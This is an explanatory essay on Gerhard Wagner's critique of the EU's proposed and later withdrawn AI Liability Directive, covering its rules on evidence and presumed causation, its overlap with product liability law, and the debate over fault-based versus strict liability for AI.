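# Gerhard Wagner on the Proposed and Withdrawn EU AI Liability Directive

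## What did the Commission propose in 2022, and how did Wagner read its rules?

The AI Liability Directive was a proposed European Union law on lawsuits over harm from artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, published the proposal on 28 September 2022 and announced its withdrawal in February 2025, so it never took effect. The directive was meant to help people prove in court claims they already had under national law, and it would not have created a new right to compensation. Nearly all of its substance was in two articles, one on access to evidence and one on causation.

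Gerhard Wagner has been a professor of private law, business law and the economic analysis of law in Berlin since 2013, according to Humboldt-Universität zu Berlin's *Prof. Dr. Gerhard Wagner*, and previously directed an institute for civil procedure in Bonn. Wagner (2022), in *Liability Rules for the Digital Age*, examined each provision of the proposal and came to doubt that the EU needed it. Wagner (2023), in *Produkthaftung für das digitale Zeitalter*, promised German lawyers a separate article on the directive. That article, subtitled *Viel Rauch, wenig Feuer* ("much smoke, little fire"), came out the same year.

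### Fault, strict liability and the trouble with proof

European liability law is based mainly on fault. Under fault-based liability, the injured person must prove that the defendant breached a duty of care, that harm occurred, and that the breach caused the harm. Strict liability does not require fault. In Germany and France, for example, the keeper of a car is liable for road accidents even if they were not careless. Countries differ considerably in how widely they apply strict liability. Wagner describes French law as having something like a general rule of strict liability for any object, while Germany has a list of specific hazards, such as cars, aircraft and installations that affect the environment.

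Product liability is a separate regime, which the EU harmonised in its 1985 directive. A manufacturer must pay for harm from a defective product, and the claimant has to prove the defect, the harm and the causal link between them. The Commission calls this no-fault liability, but Wagner doesn't really accept the label because he thinks a product defect is just another name for a manufacturer's breach of its duty of care.

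Someone injured by an AI system can already sue under these rules, since fault-based liability applies to software as much as to older technology, but the claim is difficult to prove. When a driver runs a red light and hits someone, the link between the careless act and the injury is easy to see. When an AI system is involved, the claimant must show that something a person did, such as choosing poor training data, led the system to produce a particular output, and that this output caused the damage. The explanatory memorandum and recitals of the European Commission's *AI Liability Directive* (2022) name opacity, complexity and autonomous behaviour as features that can make such proof excessively difficult or even impossible. The Commission also expected high up-front costs and longer proceedings to deter some victims from suing.

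The Commission was also concerned about businesses. Courts might improvise to reach fair results, and national parliaments might write their own AI rules, which would leave companies facing 27 different regimes. The Commission's evidence was a public consultation with 233 responses and several preparatory studies. The memorandum cites no lawsuit that had failed for lack of proof about an AI system, so the Commission was acting on a predicted problem. That may explain its caution. Most business respondents considered strict liability disproportionate, and companies warned against shifting the whole burden of proof onto defendants. The Commission chose rebuttable presumptions, facts that a court treats as true unless the defendant disproves them, as the "least interventionist tool". It postponed the question of strict liability to a review five years after the deadline for national implementation.

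On the same day it published the European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive on liability for defective products* (2022), a full revision of the 1985 directive. The Commission meant the two texts as a package. The product liability proposal dealt with manufacturers and others in the supply chain who answer for defective products, and the AI Liability Directive with fault-based claims against anyone, for whatever kind of damage national law compensates. (Wagner's doubts about the second text start from how much the two overlap.)

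Despite its broad title, the directive covered only fault-based claims outside contract. National law would still determine what counts as fault, which losses deserve compensation and how much the defendant pays. Member States could keep or adopt rules more generous to claimants. Article 1(3)(b), which Wagner's article cites as "art 3 lit b", apparently by mistake, left product liability claims untouched. One recital also excluded the large group of cases in which a human makes the harmful decision and the AI system only supplies advice, because the European Commission considered causation no harder to prove than usual in those cases.

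Wagner also questioned whether the directive could cover state liability. Public authorities can be users of AI systems under the draft AI Act, the EU's safety regulation for AI, so, according to the memorandum, the directive may apply to them. Some countries treat state liability as ordinary tort law and others as administrative law, and Wagner thought it unclear whether the EU had the power to legislate on it for matters such as policing and border control.

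### Getting at the evidence

The draft AI Act required those who build and operate high-risk AI systems, meaning systems in categories with special safety duties, to keep documentation and logs. It gave an injured person no right to see these records, but Article 3 of the AI Liability Directive would have added one.

A national court could order the provider or professional user of a high-risk system to hand over relevant evidence about it. The provider is whoever develops the system and markets it or puts it into service under their own name. People who had not yet sued could also apply for an order if they had first asked the provider or user for the evidence and been refused. They needed enough facts and evidence to make a claim for damages plausible, and they had to name a specific system that they suspected of causing the damage. During a lawsuit, the court could also order disclosure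 from a provider or user who was not the defendant, but only after the claimant had made all proportionate attempts to get the evidence from the defendant. Courts could also order the preservation of evidence.

Article 3(4) limited an order to what was necessary and proportionate, for example the parts of a data set that would prove a breach of the AI Act. Courts had to weigh trade secrets and other confidential information, and could restrict who saw the documents or attended the hearing. Anyone who received an order had to have a way to contest it.

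Wagner saw no basis for the common worry among European companies that disclosure would mean American-style pre-trial discovery, in which each side can demand large quantities of the other's files. The rule was not new, since it followed the model of a 2004 EU directive on enforcing intellectual property rights, and its plausibility requirement would screen out speculative requests. The losing side in most European countries also pays the winner's costs, which makes it expensive to sue merely to extort a settlement. He seems right about abuse, but the cost rule also burdens honest claimants, and the Commission believed the expense of AI litigation was already deterring them from suing.

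A defendant might still decide it was better off ignoring the order. To discourage this, Article 3(5) required the court to presume the breach of the duty of care that the evidence was meant to prove if the defendant failed to disclose or preserve that evidence. The defendant could try to rebut the presumption. It applied only to a defendant in a pending claim for damages, not to a company that refused a private request or a third party that ignored a court's order. Courts could still enforce their orders by ordinary means.

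Wagner refers here to a presumption of fault, while the heading of article 3 uses "non-compliance" to mean the same thing. He observes that the draft treats fault and breach of a duty of care as interchangeable, and he attributes this to confusion in national legal doctrine, which the drafters sensibly did not try to resolve.

### The presumption of causation

Article 4 is the most complicated part of the proposal, and also the easiest to overestimate. The harm in an AI case comes about through a chain:

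breach of duty → output of the AI system → damage

"Output" here includes a failure to produce one, such as when a system does not raise an alarm. Wagner stresses that the presumption covered only the arrow on the left, from the defendant's fault to the AI system's output. The claimant still had to prove in the ordinary way that the defendant had broken a duty and that the AI system had caused the harm, unless article 3(5) or a more generous national rule applied.

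For the court to presume that left-hand link, article 4(1) set three conditions:

- The claimant had proved the defendant's fault, or the court had presumed it under article 3(5), and the duty in question was "directly intended to protect against the damage that occurred".
- It was reasonably likely, in the circumstances, that the fault had influenced the output.
- The claimant had proved that the output, or its absence, gave rise to the damage.

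Under the European Commission's recitals, ignoring instructions for use meant to keep people safe can trigger the presumption when somebody gets hurt. Failing to file documents with an authority can't trigger it, because filing rules don't directly protect against physical injury and a missing document is unlikely to change what the system does. The likely influence of a breach is easy to see when a system may operate only within a certain area and the accident happens outside it.

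The condition of reasonable likelihood weakens the presumption, because a claimant must already show that the fault probably played some role in the output. In effect, the rule lowers the standard of proof for the link between fault and output, so the term "presumption" somewhat overstates what it does. Wagner makes this criticism of a related rule in the product liability proposal, where he would have preferred an open relaxation of the standard of proof. He doesn't repeat it for article 4, but it seems to apply there about as well.

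#### Providers of high-risk systems

Article 4(2) narrowed the duties that counted in claims against the provider of a high-risk system. The condition of fault was met "only" if the provider had failed to meet one of five sets of requirements in the draft AI Act: quality of training, validation and testing data; transparency; design for human oversight; accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity; and prompt correction, withdrawal or recall of a system that does not comply.

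Wagner found this closed list hard to justify. It shuts out any further duty that national courts might develop, including any the drafters may have overlooked, for the group whose systems carry the highest risk. He was surprised that the list omits the duty to run a risk management system, which article 9 of the draft AI Act imposed. The omission matters less than it might seem, because the opening words of article 4(2) require the court to consider the provider's risk management when it decides whether one of the five requirements was breached. Poor risk management could therefore be evidence of a breach, but it would not itself be a breach.

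The Commission justified the word "only" in recital 26 on the ground that the AI Act was meant to harmonise the requirements for high-risk systems completely, so national courts should not impose more on a provider who met them. The strength of that argument depends on how complete the AI Act's list of duties is. Wagner concedes that "accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity" is probably broad enough to cover the usual standard of care in tort law, so on his reading the closed list would have excluded little in practice. He was also puzzled that the list omits the practices that article 5 of the draft AI Act bans outright, and he thought a claimant who proved such a breach should still be able to use the presumption. The wording does not allow this against a provider of a high-risk system, so the claimant would have to recast the banned practice as a breach of a listed requirement, such as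 data quality or oversight.

#### Professional users of high-risk systems

Article 4(3) named two kinds of fault for users. One was failing to use or monitor the system according to its instructions, or to suspend its use where necessary. The other was feeding the system input data that the user controlled and that were irrelevant to its intended purpose. The provision did not include the word "only", so Wagner inferred that courts could add duties from national law, which recital 26 confirms. This made the closed list for providers look even odder.

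He nevertheless predicted that the presumption would rarely matter against users. A user who follows the manual and supplies suitable data has met all their duties under the draft AI Act, so there is no breach to trigger the presumption. Wagner thought this fitting because users have little control over how an autonomous system behaves. His prediction depends on national courts keeping users' other duties limited. The European Commission envisaged slightly more demanding duties. Recital 24 mentions a duty to choose a system with particular characteristics for certain tasks, or to keep some groups of people from being exposed to a particular system. A hospital could have breached such a duty by buying the wrong diagnostic tool, even if it followed the manual exactly.

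#### Exceptions, ordinary systems and private individuals

Article 4(4), which Wagner does not discuss in his article, lifted the presumption of causation for high-risk systems if the defendant showed that the claimant could reasonably get enough evidence and expertise to prove the causal link. Together with the disclosure rules, this gave defendants a decent reason to cooperate, because by handing over good documentation they avoided the presumption of breach and might also avoid the presumption of causation.

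For AI systems that are not high-risk, article 4(5) allowed the presumption only if the court found it excessively difficult for the claimant to prove the link between breach and output. Article 3 did not apply to these systems, so claimants could not get a disclosure order under the directive or rely on a presumed breach if the defendant failed to disclose evidence. They had to prove fault by the means available under national procedure.

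Article 4(6) protected private individuals. Someone who used an AI system for personal, non-professional purposes would face the presumption only if they materially interfered with the conditions of its operation, or failed to set those conditions when required and able to do so. Wagner argued that this paragraph had no scope, because the directive took its definition of "user" from the AI Act, and that definition excluded personal, non-professional activity. In his view, the directive therefore did not cover private individuals at all.

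This is one of the less convincing points in his reading. Article 4(6) refers to a "defendant" rather than a "user", and article 2 defines a defendant as the person against whom someone brings a claim for damages, without mentioning profession. Recital 15 refers to the fault of "a person, for example the provider or the user", which suggests that others could be liable too, and recital 29 discusses private individuals at length. The drafting is clumsy, since recital 29 calls them "non-professional users", a contradiction in terms under the AI Act's definition, but a court could have given article 4(6) a sensible meaning. Wagner's argument does work for article 3, which allows disclosure orders only against providers, those with providers' obligations, and users.

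Article 4(7) let every defendant rebut the presumption of causation, in particular by showing that the fault could not have caused the damage.

### An illustration: the rejected job applicant

In an invented example, a 58-year-old applies for a job online, and a hiring system scores the application and automatically rejects it within minutes. The applicant hears from others of the same age who were rejected in the same way, and suspects that the developer trained the system on the records of a young workforce. The European Commission's *Questions and answers* (2022) also uses AI-enabled recruitment as an example of when victims could ask for disclosure.

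The applicant asks the developer for information about the training data, doesn't get it, and sues for damages under national law. The other applicants' stories make the claim plausible, so the court orders the developer to disclose the relevant parts of the data documentation. When the developer ignores the order, the court presumes under article 3(5) that the training data did not meet the AI Act's quality requirements, because the documentation would have shown whether it did.

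This presumed breach can serve as the fault that article 4(1) requires. The court still has to accept that the data requirements directly protect against this kind of harm, and that unsuitable data are reasonably likely to have influenced the score. If it does, it also presumes that the bad data led to the low score. Wagner calls this a "cascade" of presumptions. (Article 4(2), read by itself, says that the claimant must have "demonstrated" the provider's breach, which might seem to block the cascade. But article 3(5) expressly mentions the breaches listed in article 4(2), so the drafters evidently wanted it to work against providers.)

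The directive does not presume that the low score caused the loss. The applicant must still prove that the rejection followed from the score and led to damage, which could be hard if 300 people applied for one post. If a recruiter had looked at the score and then made the decision, the case would probably fall outside the directive, because the system would only have advised a human. This is a serious restriction for hiring, where employers can easily have a person make the final decision. The developer can also still produce the documentation and show that the data were fine, or show that the system rejected the application for lack of a required licence. Even if the applicant overcomes these obstacles, the claim fails unless national law awards damages for such a rejection.

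If the applicant had sued the employer, the presumed breach would have had to concern the employer's own, much more limited duties, such as using the system according to its instructions.

### Three bodies of law at once

In this case, the applicant's lawyer would need national tort law for the claim and the amount of damages, the AI Act for the duties the developer may have broken, and the AI Liability Directive for the rules of evidence. Wagner's main objection to the design was that the three make sense only in combination. He expected the result to burden lawyers and courts and to leave defendants unsure of their exposure. He also expected it to bring injured people very limited benefits, because the directive did not change what he called "the heart of liability", meaning the elements of the claim, the interests it protects and the calculation of damages.

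The proposed directive depended heavily on the AI Act. Article 2 adopted the Act's definitions of AI system, high-risk AI system, provider and user. Wagner thought the definition of an AI system was so broad that it covered almost any software of even mild sophistication, and he pointed out that the high-risk category included toys with AI as a safety component. The AI Act was itself only a draft in 2022, so uncertainty about its final form carried over into the liability rules, including which duties the presumptions would eventually attach to.

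That part of the complaint was resolved in July 2024, after the AI Act was finished, when the Commission's staff sent national delegations a revised text. The European Commission's *AI Liability Directive* (2024) adapted the proposal to the final regulation, for instance by replacing "users" with "deployers". It kept the layering, which was deliberate. The Commission had decided not to touch concepts such as fault and damage because their meaning varies so much between Member States. A directive that a lawyer could read by itself would have had to harmonise those concepts, for AI alone, across 27 legal systems. Wagner also did not think the EU could do that.

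## What would the directive have added to product liability law?

Wagner's main objection to the directive is that most injured people would have got the same help from the product liability proposal. The extra complexity might have been worth accepting if the directive had given them something more.

### The overlap argument

In steps, the argument runs like this:

1. Both proposals are chiefly about the manufacturer. The AI Liability Directive uses the AI Act's word "provider", but the definition is almost identical to that of a manufacturer in the product liability proposal. Wagner suspects that the drafters of the AI Act chose the other word because they wanted to cover public authorities as well as companies.
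2. AI systems count as products. The 2022 proposal names software explicitly, which would have settled a long dispute about the 1985 directive, whose German text speaks of movable things.
3. People who sue a manufacturer under the 2022 proposal already get a right to evidence, a presumption against a manufacturer who withholds it, and presumptions of causation.
4. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control is liable as if they had made it. A user who overrides the safety features of an AI system would therefore face product liability too.
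5. For personal injury and damage to private property, the second directive has almost nothing left to do.

On Wagner's account, the provisions match up as follows:

| | AI Liability Directive | 2022 product liability proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Access to evidence | Art 3(1): disclosure by court order, for high-risk AI systems | Art 8: disclosure by court order, for all products |
| Evidence withheld | Art 3(5): court presumes a breach of duty | Art 9(2)(a): court presumes a defect |
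| Causation | Art 4: court presumes the link from breach to output | Art 9(3) and (4): court presumes the link from defect to damage |
| Modified systems | Through art 28 of the draft AI Act: modifier has a provider's duties | Art 7(4): modifier is liable as a manufacturer |

Wagner concludes that the AI Liability Directive would play "no role at all" in claims against manufacturers for injury and property damage. He thinks this applies even more to importers, warehousing and dispatch firms, retailers and online platforms, because the product liability proposal placed wider obligations on them than the AI Liability Directive did.

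In Germany, a claimant can sue a manufacturer under both the harmonised product liability rules and general tort law. Tort law was useful where the 1985 directive fell short. For example, the directive excluded the first €500 of property damage, defects that developed after the sale, and liability above a cap (€85 million in Germany). The 2022 product liability proposal closed those gaps and left only some exceptions for property. Fewer people would then have needed a national tort claim against a manufacturer, so the AI Liability Directive, which helped only with national claims, would have added less.

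Product liability was in some respects more favorable to claimants. Under article 9(2), a court would also presume a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. The AI Liability Directive had no equivalent. Its presumption of causation also extended only to the system's output, whereas the product liability presumptions extended to the damage.

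The AI Liability Directive went further than the product liability proposal in one respect. It let people apply for evidence before they sued, and it let courts order the preservation of evidence. Someone injured by a high-risk AI system could therefore have used the directive to see the documents before deciding whether to sue. In *The European AI Liability Directives* (2023), Philipp Hacker, a law professor at the European University Viadrina, recommended adding both features to article 8 of the product liability proposal. "No role at all" is slightly too strong, although a short amendment to article 8 would have achieved the same thing.

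The argument is weakest on users. The European Commission gave the example of a company that delivers packages by drone and ignores the instructions for use. If the drone injures a pedestrian but has no defect, and the company hasn't modified it, the pedestrian has no product liability claim against the company. The pedestrian has to prove fault under national law, which the AI Liability Directive was meant to make easier.

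Wagner accepts that the directive might apply most naturally to users, but he expects it to do little there because users have few duties. This argument doesn't cover the pedestrian who does have a case. Elsewhere in the article, he gives a better reply, that national law often already imposes strict liability for dangerous machines. The strength of this reply depends on the country, and Germany's list of hazards may not include a new kind of machine.

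### Harm that product liability does not cover

The European Commission answered the charge of duplication by saying that the AI Liability Directive would cover "any type of damage and any type of victim". Wagner accepts that the directive reached further than product liability, so he looks for its practical value in three areas where national tort law protects people and product liability does not: business property, personality rights and pure economic loss.

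#### Business property

Wagner gives the example of a car with autonomous driving functions that causes an accident and damages a private car and a delivery van. The owner of the private car can sue the manufacturer under the product liability rules. The van's owner has to rely on national tort law, because the 2022 product liability proposal excluded property used exclusively for professional purposes. In Wagner's view, tort law imposes largely the same liability on manufacturers, but without the disclosure duty and the presumptions. The AI Liability Directive would have added these if the fault lay in the AI system rather than, for example, the brakes.

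The example may not work as well as Wagner thought. Hacker points out that the draft AI Act classed autonomous vehicles as high-risk but exempted them from all its core obligations, because they have their own safety legislation. Articles 3 and 4 of the AI Liability Directive referred to those obligations. If Hacker is right that the references have no effect for such vehicles, the van's owner would have gained little from the directive. The van's owner could also sue the owner or driver of the autonomous vehicle, since every EU country has liability rules aimed at them. The dispute with the manufacturer is therefore largely about whether the manufacturer or a car insurer ends up paying.

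Wagner thought the exclusion of business property made no sense. It comes from the idea that product liability exists to protect consumers, whereas he sees its purpose as giving manufacturers a reason to make safe products, whoever owns the property that gets damaged. He found the exclusion especially perverse for data. Losing the only copies of family photographs is painful but usually causes no financial loss, while a company that loses its business data can lose a lot of money, yet the proposal protected only the photographs. Hacker agrees with Wagner about business property, and both would have widened product liability to cover it, which would have removed this reason for a second directive.

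(Wagner mentions one smaller gap of the same kind. Product liability does not cover damage to the defective product itself, though some countries allow such claims in tort.)

#### How a breach of the AI Act could support a claim

In the other two areas, the outcome depends on what national tort law protects, and here the AI Act becomes important. Under section 823(2) of the German Civil Code, breaching a statutory rule intended to protect individuals (a "protective norm") is a tort in itself. Some other countries have no such tort, but their courts still consult statutory duties when deciding whether someone was careless. Courts can find fault more easily when a legislature has written the duty down than when they have to derive it from the idea of a reasonable person.

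The AI Liability Directive could not be a protective norm, because it contained no rules of conduct. The AI Act contains many. Wagner expected courts to treat some of them as protective, as English and German courts had done with other product safety rules. A claimant would then have to establish four things:

- The AI Act imposed a duty on the defendant.
- The duty was meant to protect people like the claimant from this kind of harm.
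- The defendant breached the duty.
- The breach caused the harm.

Articles 3 and 4 would have helped claimants prove the breach and part of the causal link. The claim would have come from the AI Act and national law together. Wagner describes this as private enforcement of the AI Act, since injured people would enforce its duties through the courts.

Product safety law had previously protected only life, body and health. The AI Act was also meant to protect fundamental rights, including dignity, privacy and equal treatment, and Wagner regards this as its prime purpose. A breach of the Act could therefore support claims for kinds of harm that safety rules had never covered.

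#### Personality rights and discrimination

Product liability has never covered personality rights, which protect interests such as dignity, reputation and privacy. For a long time nobody noticed, because machines and medicines don't normally insult people or invade their privacy. Software can do both. Wagner gives the example of speech recognition software that produces language insulting a particular group or casting its members in a false light. No court had yet decided whether the manufacturer would be liable. He concedes that the directive "could do some good" in this area.

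Discrimination is harder to cover. As Wagner explains it, unequal treatment violates the general right of personality only if it also demeans the victim and the intention to discriminate becomes known to the victim or to others. A scoring system that marks down applicants from one ethnic group without anyone noticing might never meet that test. Wagner thought the AI Act could lead courts to take a more generous approach, since it repeatedly stresses non-discrimination. The EU's anti-discrimination directives and article 21 of its Charter of Fundamental Rights might also count as protective norms.

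Wagner doubts that computer programs discriminate more than people do, given how often human bias goes unnoticed. He may be right, but that affects only the number of claims, and someone whom a program has treated unfairly still needs to prove it.

#### Pure economic loss

Pure economic loss is financial loss that doesn't result from injury or property damage. Wagner's examples are a bank that wrongly refuses a loan and an automated adviser that gives investors bad advice. The draft AI Act referred several times to credit institutions' use of AI, so Wagner thought it had to be read as protecting people against financial harm from such use. Its duties might therefore support a tort claim.

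Wagner wanted courts to be careful with this idea because banks and investment advisers usually owe their duties under a contract, and he thought tort law should not become a second way of enforcing contracts. German courts can reject a claim based on a protective norm if the claim doesn't fit the liability system as a whole.

Wagner worries more that courts would go on to impose general negligence liability for financial loss. He quotes Benjamin Cardozo, then a judge on New York's highest court, who warned in *Ultramares v Touche* (1931) that a careless slip could expose accountants to liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". While a careless driver can hit only the people nearby, a wrong figure in a set of accounts can mislead any number of lenders and investors for years, and the accountant cannot know who they are. Wagner calls general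 negligence liability for such losses unacceptable and says that the AI Act must not introduce it indirectly.

He also opposed extending product liability to either kind of harm, at least for now. Personality rights require courts to balance competing interests, and he thinks product liability is unsuited to that. Strict liability for financial loss would go further than the negligence rule he already rejects.

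Wagner's 2022 verdict on the directive was "certainly not nothing, but also not much". In that conclusion he counted only personality rights and financial interests. He had earlier included business property, and he does not explain why he left it out.

### The case for a second law

Hacker also thinks that a defect usually amounts to a breach of duty, and he considers the division between the two proposals artificial. But he concludes that the EU should have merged them into one regulation, with the same rules on evidence for every claim, and made it cover more kinds of harm.

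Hacker's main argument is that the important uses of high-risk AI in the digital economy are hiring, credit scoring and insurance pricing. When these go wrong, the victim typically loses money but suffers no physical injury. Product liability excludes this loss, so Hacker feared that the liability rules would be a "paper tiger" in the field for which the EU had designed them. The overlap argument doesn't address this concern, because it covers only injury and private property.

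Wagner has to rely on Cardozo's concern about indeterminate liability, which gives him only a partial reply. When a bank's system scores a loan application, the bank knows who the applicant is and how much they want to borrow, so neither the class of victims nor the size of the loan is indeterminate in the way that worried Cardozo. Investment advice sold to thousands of customers is closer to the accountants' case, but even there the provider usually knows who the customers are. A rule limited to people whom a system has scored would avoid most of the danger, and Wagner accepts that the AI Act might support claims in certain such cases.

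People also need the most help with proof in scoring cases. Hacker contrasts scoring with classification, such as face recognition, where a wrong identification is obvious once somebody checks. A credit score cannot be checked against a true value, so even a claimant with full access to the model may have to hire an expert to show that anything went wrong. The system is also supposed to turn some people down, so a refusal alone proves nothing. For scoring systems, Hacker would presume that there was a defect or fault and that it caused the damage. The developer or professional user could rebut the presumption with information about the training data and measures of fairness.

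The AI Liability Directive would not have gone nearly as far, and it might not have reached many discrimination claims at all. Hacker notes that, according to the Court of Justice, liability under the EU's anti-discrimination directives does not depend on fault, while the presumption of causation in article 4 applied only to fault-based claims. Article 1, as reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)496*, appears to limit the right to evidence in article 3 to fault-based claims as well, although Hacker believed that right had no such limit. On that reading, a victim of discrimination would have had to frame the case as a fault-based claim under national law to benefit from either article. This was a serious weakness, because both professors thought the directive most useful in this area.

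The new Product Liability Directive became law while the proposed AI Liability Directive was still pending, and the EU published it in November 2024. Wagner (2025), in *EU-Produkthaftung 2.0*, places its rules on disclosure and on presumed defects and causation in articles 9 and 10, which correspond to articles 8 and 9 of its 2022 proposal. Pliauskaite (2024), in *EU Product Liability Directive Reform*, explains that the directive covers stand-alone software and AI systems. The provisions behind the overlap argument had thus survived in substance, as had the gaps. Wagner regretted that the unusually fast legislative process had left no time to free product liability from its origins in consumer protection, and he expected national tort law to keep filling the gaps.

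The adoption of the 2024 directive made it a more pressing question whether a second one was still needed. Many EU countries doubted that it was, LexBlog (2024) reported. A study commissioned by the European Parliament's legal affairs committee and published in September 2024 concluded that it was still needed. According to Agence Europe's *AI liability directive should be extended and include strict liability* (2024), the study described the AI Liability Directive as a way to fill gaps such as discrimination.

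The study isn't independent support for Hacker's earlier critique, because he was its external author. Hacker (2024), in *Proposal for a directive on adapting non-contractual civil liability rules*, also criticised the Commission for examining too few policy options and shortening its cost-benefit analysis. He recommended a very different law from the one Wagner had reviewed. It would also cover general-purpose AI, other "high-impact" systems and ordinary software, and would eventually become a regulation on software liability.

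The office of Axel Voss, the member of the European Parliament responsible for the proposed directive, made a similar case in June 2025. In Simmons & Simmons' *AI Liability Directive: Why the EU needs it* (2025), Voss's adviser Kai Zenner argued that product liability and safety law do not deal adequately with opacity, hallucinations (false statements presented as fact), bias and discrimination. He also wanted uniform rules across the EU and a fairer division of liability between large technology companies and the small firms that build on their systems.

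Wagner's argument works well for opacity. Article 9(4) of the 2022 proposal allowed a court to presume a defect, causation or both when technical complexity made proof excessively difficult. Wagner wanted to delete that paragraph because he thought the other presumptions were enough, so the overlap here was greater than he would have liked. For hallucinations, product liability is the natural route if a false output leads a machine to injure someone, but it does not cover damage to a person's reputation from a chatbot's invented accusation.

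Zenner's points about uniform rules and small firms are reasons to write a more ambitious law, but they give little support to the 2022 text. Hacker warned in 2023 that a directive setting only a minimum standard could itself fragment the market. The 2022 text also had no scheme for dividing liability among the companies that contribute to an AI system.

The strongest argument from Voss's office is still the one about bias and discrimination, and Wagner conceded much of it in 2022. By 2025 he had come to think that German equal treatment law already handled discrimination claims well, including those involving AI.

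## Did Wagner object to basing AI liability on fault?

No, Wagner accepted fault as the basis of liability for AI and thought the Commission was right not to introduce strict liability. In a 2022 article, he sharply attacked the idea of strict liability for the operators of AI systems. In the same article he called disclosure and presumptions "fair enough" but added that "the heart of liability beats somewhere else". That remark can sound like a call for tougher rules, but he did not ask for a stricter directive. He doubted that the EU needed the directive at all, because it left the elements and the amount of a claim to national law.

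### Liability follows control

Wagner sees AI as new because machines now make decisions that their users used to make. Conventional software follows instructions written in advance, while an autonomous system responds to the situation it meets. The user therefore has hardly any influence on how carefully the system acts. That depends mostly on the manufacturer, who designed it and usually keeps updating it after the sale.

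Wagner's main example is the self-driving car. The driver of an ordinary car chooses its speed and direction, but the driver of a fully autonomous car is a passenger, and bus passengers aren't liable when the bus crashes. The manufacturer even has to prevent the passenger from interfering, because interference would be far too dangerous.

Wagner (2024), in *Next Generation EU Product Liability*, summed up the principle as "liability follows control". When control over a risk moves from one party to another, the duty to pay for accidents should move too. His reason is deterrence. Manufacturers weigh the costs and benefits of safety features, and they will choose well only if they bear the costs of accidents. Liability does not make anybody safer if it falls on someone who can't prevent accidents by taking more care.

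In 2017 the European Parliament raised the idea of making AI systems legal persons that owe damages themselves. Wagner rejected it for similar reasons. An AI system without money would shield manufacturers and operators from claims. If they had to fund or insure it, victims would still bear any harm above the amount funded or insured.

### Why Wagner calls product liability duty-based

The control principle identifies who should pay, but does not settle whether that party should pay for all the harm a system causes. Wagner limited liability to harm the party should have prevented. He calls even product liability "duty-based" because he equates a defect with a breach of duty.

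His argument depends on how courts identify a defect. The 1985 directive defines a defect by the safety that a person is entitled to expect. Wagner points out that a survey would not help a court apply this test, since most people expect to be safe and have never thought about what safety costs. The court has to compare the cost of a safer design with the harm it would prevent, which is roughly how it would decide whether the manufacturer had taken reasonable care.

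In a hypothetical example, a better sensor for a delivery robot would cost €50 per robot and prevent €80 of expected accident costs, so a robot without the sensor is defective. Even with the sensor, each robot causes €200 of expected harm over its life, which nobody can prevent at a reasonable cost. As long as the robot's benefits outweigh all its costs, including accidents, it isn't defective and the manufacturer doesn't owe the €200. The manufacturer would owe it if liability did not depend on a defect.

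Other lawyers use the terms differently. Christiane Wendehorst, a law professor in Vienna, wrote in a 2022 explainer for the Ada Lovelace Institute that product liability "does not require the defendant's fault". She described strict liability as a spectrum, with liability for merely causing harm at the far end. The disagreement is partly about words, since Wendehorst also treats product liability as liability for defective products.

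Wagner's description fits bad designs and instructions better than manufacturing defects, where a single item leaves the factory in a worse state than the rest. In his expert statement for the German parliament, *Schriftliche Stellungnahme des Sachverständigen Prof. Dr. Gerhard Wagner*, Wagner (2026) notes that manufacturers are liable for manufacturing defects even though the available quality controls can't eliminate them. It is hard to describe such defects as a breach of duty. This exception probably matters little for AI, because copies of the same software are normally identical and most disputes will be about design.

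In 2022 Wagner thought it was too early to drop the defect requirement for AI. He regarded mass harm from AI as a possibility in the rather distant future. He also thought AI was unlikely to cause more harm than human-controlled systems and might greatly reduce accidents in many sectors. This is a fairly weak argument against strict liability, because a manufacturer whose systems rarely hurt anyone would rarely have to pay.

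His other argument is better. If the law dropped the defect requirement only for AI, someone injured by a non-defective machine would get compensation only if the machine ran on AI. Wagner found that hard to justify, and he did not consider dropping the requirement for all products viable. He did say lawmakers should consider liability without a defect for "a future world dominated by AI systems", but he didn't say how they would know when that point had come.

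### The Parliament's draft and the review clause

In October 2020 the European Parliament proposed a regulation under which the operators of high-risk AI systems, including autonomous vehicles, would be strictly liable. Axel Voss was its rapporteur, and later the rapporteur for the AI Liability Directive. According to Wagner, the basic idea was to modify the German rules on the liability of car keepers and apply them to all high-risk AI.

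The draft regulation covered two kinds of operator. The "frontend" operator controlled the system's operation and benefited from it, like a company that runs a fleet of delivery robots. The "backend" operator was more or less the manufacturer, if it continued to supply data and digital services after the sale. For backend operators, the 1985 product liability directive took priority. Lawyers disagreed about whether this ruled out claims against manufacturers under the draft regulation or only meant that courts had to apply product liability first. If it ruled them out, strict liability under the regulation would have fallen mainly on users.

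Wagner "emphatically and without reservations" welcomed the Commission's decision not to follow the Parliament. He thought strict liability would be pointless because an operator with little influence over a system's behaviour can't do much to make it safer.

The standard economic reply is that strict liability gives people a reason to use the system less, because they must pay even for accidents that they could not have prevented by being careful. Even if the robot company can't improve the robot, it can make fewer deliveries. Fault-based liability doesn't have this effect, because a careful operator pays nothing however often they use the system.

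Wagner accepted that strict liability could reduce use, but argued that prices could do the same. A manufacturer that is liable for accidents can charge customers according to how much they use the system, as car insurers already do. If each robot has an expected harm of €200 and travels 10,000 kilometres in its life, the manufacturer could cover that harm by charging two cents per kilometre. The company using the robot would then skip any trip that wasn't worth the extra charge.

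This works only if the manufacturer has to pay the €200. Under the duty-based liability that Wagner supports, it doesn't, because the robot has no defect. Pedestrians bear the harm, and the manufacturer has no reason to include it in the price. Wagner's reply therefore shows that strict liability for manufacturers could replace strict liability for operators. The main gap in his argument is that it does not show that product liability in its present form could do so.

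The Commission had rejected the Parliament's approach, but article 5 of the AI Liability Directive unusually required the planned five-year review to consider whether no-fault liability was appropriate for claims against the operators of certain AI systems. Wagner called this "exactly what the Parliament wanted". He feared that strict operator liability would return during the negotiations, before the review, which he said would be "the worst of all possible outcomes".

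Wagner also saw no reason to extend strict liability beyond the high-risk areas, such as cars, where national law already imposes it. A 2021 German law confirmed that this liability also applies to the keeper of an autonomous car.

Wagner says that users of autonomous cars should not bear the costs of accidents, because they no longer control the car. This principle is in tension with his reliance on the strict liability of keepers to show that the public is already protected. The two can be reconciled if the keeper's insurer pays the victim and then recovers the money from the manufacturer. But the same arrangement could work for delivery robots, so it is hard to see why strict operator liability would be the worst possible outcome.

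### The case for strict liability

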